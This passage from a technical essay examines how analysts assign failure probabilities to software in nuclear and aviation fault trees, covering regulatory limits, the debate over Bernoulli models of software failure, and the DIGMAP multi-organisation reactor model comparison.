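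The practice is far from universal. Bäckström, Holmberg and colleagues (2016) reported in *MODIG*, a Nordic project on digital reactor controls, that plant models either omitted software failures or represented them very simply as common cause failures. In *Modeling of Digital I&C and Software Common Cause Failures*, Enzinna, Jockenhoevel-Barttfeld and colleagues warn against omitting software failures, but also against using figures that are too cautious. A pessimistic figure for a failure that disables everything can hide the value of other improvements.

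For example, suppose a protective function fails once in 10,000 demands, and a designer considers adding a second function that responds to a different measurement. Both would run on the same operating system, so its failure would disable both. If the analyst assumes that the operating system has a one-in-a-million probability of failure, adding the second function cuts the calculated probability of losing protection by 99%. If the analyst assumes one in 1,000, the cut is only 9%, and the designer may decide against the addition. Enzinna and colleagues worked for AREVA, which sells such systems and benefits from low figures, but the arithmetic is the same for any vendor.

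### Where the figures come from

One widely used figure, a 10⁻⁴ probability of failure per demand, is a limit on claims. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for British inspectors, gives it as the lowest probability of failure that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. Bäckström and colleagues found it difficult to identify any other basis for the numbers in plant models. The limit indicates to applicants what a regulator will accept, but it is not evidence that a particular program fails once in 10,000 demands.

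Other figures come from the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508. The strictest level covers failure probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand. In their early studies, Enzinna and colleagues assigned a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ to a reactor trip (an automatic shutdown) that depends on one measurement, such as high pressure, and 2 × 10⁻⁵ to a trip that combines pressure and temperature. Because the developers had followed the practices that the standard prescribes for that level, the analysts assumed that the software had achieved the target. Demonstrating 10⁻⁵ by testing, at 99% confidence, would have required some 460,000 demands without a failure.

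Expert judgement fills most of the remaining gaps, especially on how often two similar programs fail together. Enzinna and colleagues recommend a beta factor between 0.1 and 0.001, depending on how much the programs share, which leaves the expert a hundredfold range. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, proposes a single factor of 0.05 for digital equipment if the plant has followed the institute's engineering framework. This proposal appears in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026), which Idaho National Laboratory wrote for the American regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

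Operating history gives a firmer basis for software that many plants share. AREVA's Teleperm XS processors had run for 250 million hours without an operating system failure, and Enzinna and colleagues used this record to calculate upper limits at 95% confidence. The failure-free test rule gives a limit of 3.0 / 250,000,000, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. They can count ordinary running time because the operating system repeats the same cycle under the same load whether or not there is an emergency. This reasoning doesn't extend to the application software, which differs from plant to plant and may contain a mistake that only an emergency would trigger.

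Idaho National Laboratory has developed a more structured method, BAHAMAS, for programs with little test data. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2021) describes its steps. The analyst picks a software failure from a hazard analysis, lists its possible causes and links them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how each cause changes the probability of the next event. The method assumes that software failures begin as human errors during development, so it estimates the probabilities of the first causes with techniques for predicting human error. The network converts these estimates into a failure probability, which a beta factor then divides between failures of single processors and failures shared by several.

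One type of processor in a reactor trip system with four redundant divisions had an estimated total failure probability of 1.87 × 10⁻⁴. Zhang and colleagues attributed 4.5% of this to failures that strike all four divisions at once. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a modified beta-factor method in *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* and attributed 43% of the same total to such failures. The probability of losing all four divisions therefore rose more than ninefold, although the estimate for each processor had not changed. In a longer report on the project, *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, Bao, Shorthill and colleagues (2022) caution that their results demonstrate the method and do not evaluate any actual system. They had very limited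 design information and test data.

### One figure from start to finish

Bäckström and colleagues publish enough of their working for a reader to trace how a figure enters the fault tree. They divide application software failures into fatal and non-fatal. A fatal failure stops the processor, which an observer can see. A non-fatal failure leaves the processor running but produces a wrong signal or none.

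For fatal failures they use operating history. Teleperm XS processors had run for 44 million hours without one, in a count that takes experience from only one of each set of redundant processors, since all of them would presumably fail together. Dividing zero failures by 44 million hours gives zero, which nobody should believe, so they use a Bayesian estimate. Their result matches a common version that adds half a failure to the count:

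rate ≈ 0.5 / 44,000,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

They assume that the plant needs the processors for 24 hours after something goes wrong:

P(fatal failure) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ × 24 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷ per demand

At 99% confidence, the failure-free test rule would give a limit about nine times higher from the same record. The estimate also assumes that normal operation challenges the error handling as much as an emergency does, an assumption they say needs more justification.

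Non-fatal failures have no comparable record, partly because they may go unnoticed. For these failures, Bäckström and colleagues start from 10⁻⁶ per demand, a figure they describe as engineering judgement, and multiply it by a factor that depends on how complex the software is and how rigorously it is checked. Nuclear safety classes run from C, the least demanding, to A. The table gives the resulting probabilities.

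| Rigour of checking | High complexity | Medium complexity | Low complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below nuclear safety classes | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Class C | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Class B | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Class A | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Beyond class A | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |

Each extra level of checking reduces the figure tenfold, the same step as between the integrity levels of IEC 61508. Bäckström and colleagues then assume that 80% of non-fatal failures produce no signal and 20% a spurious one. For a class A function of medium complexity, the probability of no signal is 8 × 10⁻⁷. If a stopped processor also sends no signal, the software leaf becomes

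8 × 10⁻⁷ + 3 × 10⁻⁷ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

Nearly three quarters of this figure comes from judgement and the rest from 44 million hours of operation. The figure is about 900 times below the crossover value in Ashmore's tree, so C would contribute far more than the pair. The judgement could be wrong by a factor of 100 without changing that order. But the same method puts complex class C software exactly at the crossover value, where even a small error could change which contribution is larger.

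### What regulators ask for

ONR starts from a much more pessimistic figure. It wants the claim for a computer-based system limited to about 0.3 failures per demand unless the operator can show that the developers did excellent work and that independent assessors examined the result thoroughly. ONR highly recommends statistical testing, although the main justification for the software should come from other methods. Where several low-integrity computer systems reduce the same risk, their combined claim should be no better than about one failure in ten demands, because one mistake could affect them all.

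The default and the limit give opposite rankings in Ashmore's tree. The pair contributes 99.7% of the risk at the default of 0.3, but only 9% at the limit of 10⁻⁴. A program that its owner has not yet justified can therefore appear to be the plant's main problem, even if it is very reliable.

In its guide, ONR normally expects conservative failure probabilities, at 95% to 99% confidence, but notes that a probabilistic safety assessment typically uses best estimates. The ATLAS consortium, a group of German and British risk specialists commissioned by ONR, found that analysts lacked guidance on producing a best estimate for software. Analysts often used a conservative figure for software and best estimates for everything else, which can make software failures "artificially dominate results".

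If a program has passed 4,603 tests without a failure, the limit at 99% confidence is 10⁻³. With that figure, the pair contributes half the risk in Ashmore's tree. At 50% confidence the limit is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the pair contributes 13%. From the same tests, an owner using the 99% limit would see the pair and C as equal problems, while an owner using the 50% limit would concentrate on C.

The consortium, which held workshops with industry and inspectors in 2022, recommended using sensitivity studies to set reliability requirements for software. Suppose the owner of Ashmore's system can accept a top-event probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵. C accounts for half of this, so the software may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Engineers can then test whether it meets that requirement instead of guessing how reliable it is. The recommendation concerned ONR's separate guide to probabilistic safety assessment.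 The 2023 guide to computer-based systems made no technical changes to the previous edition, and its next major review is due in December 2026.

American practice has relied less on a numerical limit. In 2022 Bao and colleagues wrote that regulators required only a qualitative assessment of digital systems because no suitable quantitative method existed. They also described a 2021 proposal from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, to set the failure probability of the whole digital system to 1 and calculate how much more often the reactor core would be damaged. The size of the increase would determine how much the designers had to do about software failures. Like risk achievement worth, the increase measures how much the plant depends on the system, and calculating it requires no estimate of the software's reliability. Bao and colleagues object that this deliberately cautious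 calculation may understate the safety gained from switching to digital systems.

In the 2026 report for NRC, the technical reviewers advise analysts to compare the uncertainty in plant risk with and without digital systems, and to perform sensitivity analyses for each application. They also call for better guidance and pilot studies. This is advice for future work, and NRC does not necessarily share the views in its contractors' reports. The reviewers do not specify a range over which to vary the software figure, although the choice of range can decide the result.

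### Forty-three events and no denominator

The report, NUREG/CR-7313, came out in June 2026. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) summarised it at a conference the following month in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, and still described it as under NRC review. They wanted to know whether the industry's records could replace assumed figures for digital equipment.

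American plants must report significant events to the NRC. Liu and colleagues searched the 1,580 reports from 2016 to 2023 for words such as "software" and "processor", then read all 206 matches. They confirmed 43 digital events, 23 related to hardware and 20 to software. Nine of the software events came from design or modelling errors, five from incorrect logic, five from wrong configurations or setpoints, and one from an inadequate procedure. Digital failures also caused 19 unexpected reactor trips, about 5.6% of all such trips in the period.

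The digital share of event reports rose about fourfold, from 1.37% in 2016 to 5.56% in 2023, but the number of digital events rose only from five to eight, while the total number of reports fell from 364 to 144. Plants may also have installed more digital equipment, so these figures are not enough to determine whether it became less reliable.

A failure rate requires a count of failures and a count of opportunities to fail. If the software behind the 20 events ran for 20 million hours in total, the rate was one failure per million hours, but if it ran for two billion hours, the rate was a hundred times lower. The event reports don't consistently record operating hours, demands or the number of devices in service. A second database, from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, contains 636 potential digital failures from 1997 to 2023, 178 of them related to software, but it records demands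 and running hours for equipment such as pumps and valves, not for software.

If analysts estimated a failure rate from the running hours of the hardware connected to each failed program, they would miss all the software that never failed, as NRC's contractors point out. The rate would be too high, like an accident rate that counts only drivers who have crashed. Even a correct hourly rate would not give a probability of failure on demand, because a protection program may run for years before an emergency exposes a fault in it.

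Other industries can calculate failure rates when they record operating hours as well as failures. Oak Ridge National Laboratory counted 67 computer-related incidents in about 336 million hours of commercial aviation between 1980 and 2004. That is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, though the true rate was probably higher because reporting was voluntary. The nuclear contractors propose giving each digital device an identifier and recording its operating hours and the number of demands on it. Until plants do so, Liu and colleagues consider the records useful for deciding which failures to include in a model, but insufficient for routine estimates of how often those failures happen. Where one digital failure could affect several plant functions, they suggest modelling the connections explicitly or trying extreme values.

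### Testing whether the conclusion survives

A sensitivity test should begin with the decision, because a large change in the top-event probability may leave the best choice unchanged. Suppose again that the owner of Ashmore's system can make either B or C ten times more reliable at the same cost. Improving C cuts the top-event probability by 9 × 10⁻⁶ whatever the software figure, a, is, while improving B cuts it by 0.009a.

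The analyst next chooses the widest range of software figures that the evidence allows and calculates what each option achieves at both ends. If the same option is better at both ends, the dispute over the software figure doesn't matter to this decision. Suppose the evidence allows anything from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. Improving C achieves a hundred times as much as improving B at the lower end but only a hundredth as much at the upper end, so the decision fails the test.

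An analyst may want to weigh the possibilities, and one convention is to spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of a, so that each tenfold step is equally likely. The range has four such steps, two below the crossover value of 10⁻³ and two above it. C and the pair are therefore equally likely to lead, which might suggest that the owner could choose between them at random.

The expected gains are far from even. For a range from L to U, the mean of a is

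mean = (U − L) / ln(U / L) = (0.1 − 0.00001) / ln(10,000) ≈ 0.011

On average, improving B therefore cuts the top-event probability by 0.009 × 0.011, or about 10⁻⁴, which is about eleven times the gain from improving C. The two gains would have been equal if the calculation had used 10⁻³, the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale, instead of the mean of 0.011. An analyst who enters a "best estimate" should specify whether it is the mean or the logarithmic midpoint, since the two differ elevenfold here.

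Figures between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ have a quarter of the probability but account for 90% of the mean, while those between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ account for less than 0.1%. The next table shows what happens when the analyst chooses a different range.

| Range of a | Chance that the pair leads | Mean of a | Expected gain from B, as a multiple of the gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | 0% | 0.00021 | 0.21 |
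| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² | 33% | 0.0014 | 1.4 |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹ | 50% | 0.011 | 11 |
| 10⁻⁵ to 1 | 60% | 0.087 | 87 |
| 10⁻³¹ to 10⁻¹ | 7% | 0.0014 | 1.4 |

Raising the top of the range tenfold multiplies B's advantage by about eight. Lowering the bottom has much less effect. Even when the range extends down to Ashmore's absurd 10⁻³¹, and C leads in 93% of cases, B remains the better choice on average. The upper limit therefore largely determines the result, and the analyst should have to defend that limit as carefully as a single figure.

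The top of the range is also the easiest part to test. A program that fails once in ten demands will almost certainly fail within the first hundred realistic tests. If the analyst starts with the even spread from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹ and updates it by Bayes' rule, about 170 tests without a failure make the two expected gains equal. After 460 such tests, the mean of a falls to 0.00045 and improving C is worth about twice as much as improving B. C is then the better choice, although the ranking is still uncertain because the pair has a 13% chance of leading. Ashmore's equipment could run all 460 tests in under two seconds on one processor core.

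If nobody can run such tests, the owner can compare how much risk reduction each wrong choice could lose. Choosing B when C was better would lose at most 9 × 10⁻⁶, while choosing C when B was better could lose almost 9 × 10⁻⁴, a hundred times as much. This favours B, as long as the upper end of the range is a real possibility and the software and its backup fail independently.

The test should therefore also vary the shared fraction g, the proportion of software failures that defeat the backup too. With g at 0.05, the chance that the joint failure of A and B ranks first rises from 50% to 69%. On average, reducing g tenfold would then cut the top-event probability about five times as much as making B ten times more reliable.

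## Does software have a failure probability?

Varying the software figure over a range assumes that the program has a failure probability somewhere in that range. Daniels and Tudor doubt that most programs do. They would tell a mechanical engineer who wants a reliability number for a program that it is "either a '1' or a '0'". In a 2015 exchange with Littlewood, Tudor wrote that software "either works [in the context of use] or it doesn't". If they are right, a measured figure is no more meaningful than one assumed by convention, and the analyst can only leave the software leaf blank or enter 1.

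### Randomness in the inputs

Both sides agree that software failures are systematic. Littlewood's point is that nobody knows when the triggering conditions will recur, because the inputs come from the world outside the program. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes the probability of failure on demand as a sum over every possible input x:

p = Σ (chance that x is the next input) × (1 if the program fails on x, 0 if it works)

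The sum includes both Tudor's ones and zeros, yet p can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the tank's program closes the inlet too late whenever the pressure rises faster than a certain rate, and works perfectly otherwise. If one surge in 1,000 is that fast, the program fails on one surge in 1,000, although nothing inside it is random.

Engineers also don't know which inputs would make the program fail. In their 1997 guidelines, Littlewood and Strigini therefore call the way a fault produces a failure "systematic", but treat the sequence of failures in use as random. Schäbe (2025) takes a similar view of hardware in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*. A design mistake has a definite cause, but the outside influence that triggers it arrives at a random time.

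This is enough to show that a program can have a failure probability, but estimating it by counting test results requires further assumptions. Engineers usually treat the demands on a program as a Bernoulli process, a series of trials that each end in success or failure, like repeated tosses of one coin. This model assumes that the failure probability is the same on every trial and that the outcome of one trial does not affect the others. The failure-free test rule relies on both assumptions when it raises (1 − p) to the power n.

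Daniels and Tudor call this use of the model "fundamentally flawed". Littlewood and Strigini reply in a letter that Daniels and Tudor mix up three questions: whether engineers misuse the model, whether the model suits the system, and whether there is enough evidence. They concede that there is too little evidence for airliners. The answers to the first two questions depend on the examples.

### A counter and a leap day

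In the first example, a program adds one to a 16-bit counter on every run and gives a wrong output when the counter wraps round from 65,535 to zero. The program succeeds 65,535 times and then fails on the next run, although anyone who had watched it until then would have been very confident in it.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that Daniels and Tudor never define a trial. A trial needs a known starting state, a trigger and an outcome. His example is a device that shuts down a reactor when an input line stays high for a set time. The device clears all its memory before it returns to service, so a counter in it would start from zero on each demand and never reach its limit. Ladkin agrees that the trials are not Bernoulli if the memory carries over.

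Littlewood and Strigini had already described another solution in 1997, which is to treat the starting state as part of the input. Testers set the counter to a value that earlier use could have left behind and then run the demand. If all 65,536 values are equally likely, the failure probability is one in 65,536, and about 302,000 random tests have a 99% chance of exposing the fault. The objection is therefore valid against testers who ignore stored values, but it doesn't refute the model.

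The second example is a program that can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. Littlewood and Strigini call it "a textbook mistake" to test such a program without sampling the dates on which people will use it. Ladkin adds that a record of past dates supports no conclusion about dates the program has never processed. He suggests separating the part of the program that uses the date and analysing it on its own. He also points out that operation measured in hours should be modelled as a Poisson process, the continuous-time equivalent of the Bernoulli process.

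At 99% confidence, 35,040 hours without a failure support a claim of no more than one failure in about 7,600 hours. Neither side mentions that this claim is true, since the program fails about once in 35,000 hours. But an owner who took it to mean that the program would not fail the next day would have been wrong.

The problem in this example is worse when many copies run at once. Daniels and Tudor object to treating a million copies running for one hour as equal to one copy running for a million hours. Ladkin thinks the two are the same in the respects that matter. Daniels and Tudor have the stronger argument, because hours from different copies can be added together only if the copies meet different conditions. A thousand copies running through those four years would log 35 million hours without a failure, enough to support a claim of one failure in 7.6 million hours. That is more than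 200 times better than the true rate, and all thousand copies would fail on the same day.

Testers can set a clock forward if they know that the program reads it, but Ladkin retells a case where nobody knew about the input. Experimenters jammed GPS signals in the North Sea, and a ship's radar stopped working. The manufacturer said that the radar did not use GPS, but one small component took its timing from GPS. Daniels and Tudor are therefore right to warn that engineers can't easily find everything a program depends on, and Ladkin accepts that every statistical evaluation has to deal with this problem.

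### Clustered defects and clustered failures

Daniels and Tudor's third objection is that defects cluster. In a numerical library that Hopkins and Hatton studied, about 80% of the components had no known defect. If a program has ten components and ten defects, the most likely arrangement is that two components contain all ten defects. Engineers who find one defect should therefore suspect that the same component has more.

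Ladkin doesn't see what this has to do with the Bernoulli model, and he is right. The model depends only on the total probability of meeting an input that causes a failure, regardless of where the mistakes are in the code. Even the number of mistakes is a poor guide to that probability. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

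Failures can cluster, which breaks the assumption of independence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* lists several ways this can happen. Successive inputs may stay for a while in a region where the program fails, one failure may corrupt stored values that the next run uses, or conditions may grow steadily harsher, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, measure the effect with a model that Klotz published in 1973. It adds one quantity, λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The chance of passing n tests becomes

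P(no failures) = (1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

The next table applies the formula to a program that fails once in 1,000 demands and is given 4,603 tests, which should reveal a failure 99% of the time. The average run of failures is 1 / (1 − λ) failures long.

| Average run of failures | Chance that the program passes all 4,603 tests |
|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 1% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 63% |
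| 100 | 95% |

The program fails equally often in every row. When its failures come in runs, the gaps between runs are longer, and the whole test may fall within one gap. If the runs average ten failures, the testers need about ten times as many tests for the same assurance.

Salako and Zhao then consider an assessor who gives dependence a 5% chance. As the program passes more tests, the assessor's guaranteed confidence at first rises much as it would under independence, but then peaks and falls towards zero. This happens because a good but imperfect program would eventually fail an independent test, while a bad program might pass any number of closely linked ones. A very long run of passes therefore begins to suggest a fault in the testing, such as cases that are too easy or a checker that misses wrong answers. In their preliminary results, the problem is much smaller if the assessor has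 some prior belief that the program contains no faults.

The two sides are closer than the words "fundamentally flawed" suggest. For software that acts on rare demands, testers can remove most of the dependence by restarting the program and drawing a new case for each test. Daniels and Tudor accept that the Bernoulli model may suit an interlock with no stored values. Ladkin agrees that nobody can simply take a number from the table in IEC 61508-7 and apply it to a program. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, had already described the annex containing that table as "sparse and sometimes misleading".

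Better testing can't answer one of Daniels and Tudor's objections, which is that an attacker may have planted code that waits for chosen conditions. Ladkin accepts that triggers which don't occur at random are hard to model, and Schäbe goes further, saying that the concept of probability fails when a hacker attacks a system. How often an input occurred in the past doesn't predict whether somebody will send it on purpose. A software failure figure in a fault tree therefore covers only accidental failures, not sabotage.

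### One version, one profile, one failure mode

If the randomness comes from the inputs, the failure probability depends on both the program and how it is used. Suppose the software in Ashmore's tree fails only on fast surges. At one plant, one surge in 5,000 is fast, so the software figure is 0.0002 and the joint failure of software and backup contributes 17% of the risk. At another plant, one surge in 200 is fast, so the figure is 0.005 and the joint failure contributes 83%. The owners run identical code, but the first should improve C and the second should improve the software or its backup.

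Daniels and Tudor say one limit of the statistical method is that a claim holds only for the version tested, on the same hardware and with an identical operational profile. Their example is Ariane 5, a rocket lost after its designers reused software from Ariane 4 on a different flight path. Zhao takes the opposite side of the argument but reaches the same conclusion, and applies it to language models, where two users may disagree on what counts as a failure.

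Evidence gathered before a change can still be useful afterwards. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has operated in winter and will now operate in summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% sure that the car is at least as safe in summer. Under their cautious method, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. More winter driving soon stops helping, because it can't remove the remaining 10% doubt that the car is at least as safe in summer. They assume that the software stays the same and leave updates to later work.

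A figure also has to refer to one kind of failure. Suppose testers simulate 10,000 surges and record ten failures. Nine are wrong log entries, and one leaves the inlet open. The total failure rate is 10⁻³, but the leaf should use only the rate of failures that leave the inlet open, which is about 10⁻⁴. In Ashmore's tree, using the total would raise the pair's share of the risk from 9% to 50%.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that lumping all failures together can make an assessment too optimistic. They consider a safety monitor that may raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. After one failure of unknown type, a long enough run without failures restores the assessor's confidence to 95%. But if the record identifies the failure as a false alarm, there may be no run long enough to do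 so. Unless the assessor can give a minimum probability for each type of failure, they can't rule out that a good monitor would never raise a false alarm and that this one is therefore bad, a possibility hidden when the record omits the type of failure.

Analysts who use a single figure for every software event in a plant model ignore all these differences. The figure may do as a first screening value, but nobody can defend it as an estimate for each program in each of its uses. Researchers who studied plant models for ONR recommended guidance on breaking digital systems down by function, partly to reduce excessive caution. After such a breakdown, several leaves of the fault tree may describe the same program, so analysts can't treat them as independent.

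### Correct software, unsafe requirements

Even exhaustive testing can't reveal a mistake in the specification. Daniels and Tudor describe three cases in which the requirement itself was unsafe.

On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw. The requirements allowed the software to deploy the ground spoilers and reverse thrust only when both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight. This condition delayed the braking, which contributed to the accident. On 17 July 2007 another A320 overran the runway at São Paulo. One of its thrust reversers was out of order, and the pilot pulled only the other engine's lever into reverse. The requirements allowed the software to deploy braking equipment only when both levers were at idle or reverse.

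The Boeing 737 MAX accidents of October 2018 and March 2019 involved a system called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down. According to Daniels and Tudor, its software implemented the requirements correctly, but those requirements led to full nose-down trim after a sensor failure.

The program would have passed a test against its specification in all these situations. Let a be the probability that the program departs from its specification, and u the probability that a demand arises in which the specified response is dangerous. The leaf in the fault tree should then contain roughly a + u. Suppose 46,000 clean tests support an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ for a, while u is 10⁻³. An analyst who enters 10⁻⁴ in Ashmore's tree calculates that the pair contributes 9% of the risk, when it contributes 52%. More tests of the same kind would lower the limit on a but would not change u.

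In a fault tree for the 737 MAX, a leaf called "MCAS software fails" would not have covered the dangerous sequence, even with the correct probability. In that sequence, a sensor failed and the software then worked as designed. The tree needs a branch in which the sensor gives a false reading and the software acts on it. The software is almost certain to do so, so the branch's probability depends almost entirely on the sensor and on whether the pilots can recover.

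Testers can find some of these mistakes by simulating the whole system instead of checking only the software's output. They can simulate the landing and check whether the aircraft stops on the runway, or simulate the tank and check whether it bursts. This makes u measurable in principle. But if the people who build the simulator share the specifier's mistaken belief about how fast pressure rises, the simulated tank will survive surges that would burst the real one.

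Daniels and Tudor would put the effort into improving requirements with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for checking specifications and programs. They report a 2018 trial at Warwick in which engineers looked for 48 errors planted in the requirements and designs of six car functions. Human review and two software tools each found all 48. A tool from D-RisQ, Tudor's company, also found a 49th that nobody had planted, and took 60% to 80% less time. Such tools can detect requirements that are incomplete or contradict one another. But the Warsaw rule was clear and consistent, so to find its danger, someone would have had to think of a landing in which one strut was slow to register weight. Schäbe makes the general point that a specification can be complete only as far as the hazard analysis has found the hazards.

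### Evidence for a particular system

Ladkin describes a colleague whose company makes sensors for safety-critical industrial processes. Their software has caused no failure in decades, but the company wrote it before IEC 61508:2010 existed. As Ladkin reads the standard, using the sensors in a new application would nominally require the company to rewrite the software, replacing a program that has a long record with one that has almost none. He argues that refusing to evaluate software statistically leaves this problem unsolved.

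The company could look for facts that would show whether the old record supports a figure. It would need to show that the sensors in service ran the version it wants to sell, and that the new process will feed the software the same range of values in similar proportions. It would need a list of everything the software reads, including clocks, stored values and inputs to library functions. It would also need to know how customers noticed and reported failures, because a clean record is weak evidence if wrong readings went unnoticed.

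Independence is harder to establish from the record. With no failures to examine, the company cannot observe whether one failure tends to follow another, so it has to infer λ from the sensor's design. If the sensor clears its memory before each measurement, there are good grounds for assuming a low value. If it averages over the last hour, the company lacks those grounds and should treat a longer stretch of operation as a single trial, which leaves it with fewer trials.

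## How far the software figure moves the results of reactor models

Nuclear analysts have checked how much an uncertain software figure matters in a model of a whole reactor. In the DIGMAP project (2017 to 2021), six organisations separately modelled one simplified reactor from the same design and failure data. *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C* (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023) summarises the results, and the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Digital I&C PSA* (2024) gives the full account. I&C stands for instrumentation and control.

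### Six models of one reactor

The models cover one type of accident, in which the reactor loses its main supply of water. The participants assumed that this happens once in 20 years. The reactor then has to shut down, and other systems have to keep it cool. Each of these cooling systems has only one set of pumps and valves.

A computerised protection system starts them. It has four divisions, each with its own sensors, and each division contains two subsystems that monitor different signs of trouble. For example, subsystem A triggers an emergency shutdown, or scram, if the pressure in the containment is too high, and subsystem B triggers one if the water level in the reactor is too low. In each subsystem, one unit compares the sensor readings with their limits and a second unit counts votes from the four divisions. Two votes are normally enough to start the action.

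The participants assigned a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per demand to platform software, which runs on six kinds of electronic module in each subsystem, and 10⁻⁴ to application software, which contains the rules for comparing and voting. Porthin and colleagues call these figures illustrative, and the agency warns against using the project's data in real assessments.

The next table gives the calculated frequency of core damage and the probability of losing the whole protection system. The last three columns are totals of the shared failures that Porthin and colleagues list for each model.

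| Organisation | Core damage per year | Loss of protection system | Part due to software | Software share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDF (France) | 6.33 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.42 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.60 × 10⁻⁴ | 66% |
| GRS (Germany) | 6.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.21 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.11 × 10⁻⁴ | 3% |
| KAERI (South Korea) | 6.28 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.27 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.60 × 10⁻⁴ | 70% |
| NRG (Netherlands) | 7.78 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.39 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.55 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% |
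| ÚJV (Czechia) | 7.30 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.47 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.66 × 10⁻⁴ | 15% |
| VTT (Finland) | 6.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.37 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.60 × 10⁻⁴ | 67% |

The highest of the six core damage frequencies is only 24% above the lowest. The level of detail made little difference. EDF's model has 64 leaves and KAERI's has 2,664, yet their totals are within 1% of each other. When the participants corrected for every difference in their assumptions, all six totals agreed to within 1%.

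The two models give very different shares for software. Suppose the owner of this reactor can make either the protection system's software or its hardware ten times more reliable. In VTT's model, better software cuts the probability of losing the system by 61% and better hardware cuts it by 29%. In GRS's model, the cuts are 3% and 87%. If two owners, one using each model, compared only their core damage frequencies, they would think that their analysts agreed, but the first would spend money on software and the second on hardware.

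### Why the shares differ

GRS's low share comes from its beta factor, the proportion of failures assumed to strike all the duplicates at once. Most participants used a beta factor of 1, or close to it, for identical copies of a program, so that a failure of one copy is a failure of them all. GRS used 0.042. Its figure for a shared failure of the voting software was therefore

0.0001 × 0.042 = 0.0000042

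while VTT's was 0.0001, or 24 times as high.

GRS took the value 0.042 from a set of hardware parameters that earlier researchers had derived from analogue equipment. To keep its model small, it combined the hardware and software failures of each unit into one leaf and applied this single beta factor to the combination. In effect, GRS assumed that when one copy of a program fails, the others keep working about 96% of the time. That is hard to defend for identical copies that receive nearly the same readings.

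The same shortcut made hardware contribute more to core damage in GRS's model than in VTT's. The Nuclear Energy Agency calculates that the shortcut raised GRS's estimate of core damage frequency by 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ a year through hardware and lowered it by 0.75 × 10⁻⁵ a year through software. The two effects largely cancelled out, so GRS's total looks unremarkable.

A beta factor of 1 between the two subsystems is also open to question. Porthin and colleagues suggest that the platform software in A and B might not always fail together, because it supports different safety functions and the designers could give the two subsystems slightly different cycle times. Operating records can't yet settle this, partly because, as Liu and colleagues note, the industry does not classify digital failure modes consistently.

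Idaho National Laboratory's case study of a reactor trip system, described earlier, has the same weakness. It derives two estimates for processor failures shared by all four divisions, 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 8.0 × 10⁻⁵, from the same figure for a single processor. If shared hardware failures were as likely as in VTT's model, the processor failures would account for 10% of the combined total with the lower estimate and 51% with the higher one. An analyst could get the single-processor figure exactly right and still not know whether to reduce the processor failures or the hardware failures first.

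ÚJV used a high beta factor for most of its software but interpreted the agreed figures differently from the other participants. The others applied 10⁻⁵ to the platform software on each kind of module, so six kinds of module contributed 6 × 10⁻⁵. ÚJV took 10⁻⁵ as the total for a whole subsystem and divided it between the two units, and it divided the 10⁻⁴ for application software in the same way. Its software total was 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, compared with VTT's 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

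The project's reference data listed software figures separately for each module, so ÚJV departed from them. Porthin and colleagues note that a single estimate for a system's software can be hard to divide between platform and application, so analysts of real plants may face a similar choice. The choice can change whether software or hardware ranks higher. If VTT had kept its own hardware figures but used ÚJV's software figures, the software share would have dropped from 67% to 46%, making hardware the larger contributor.

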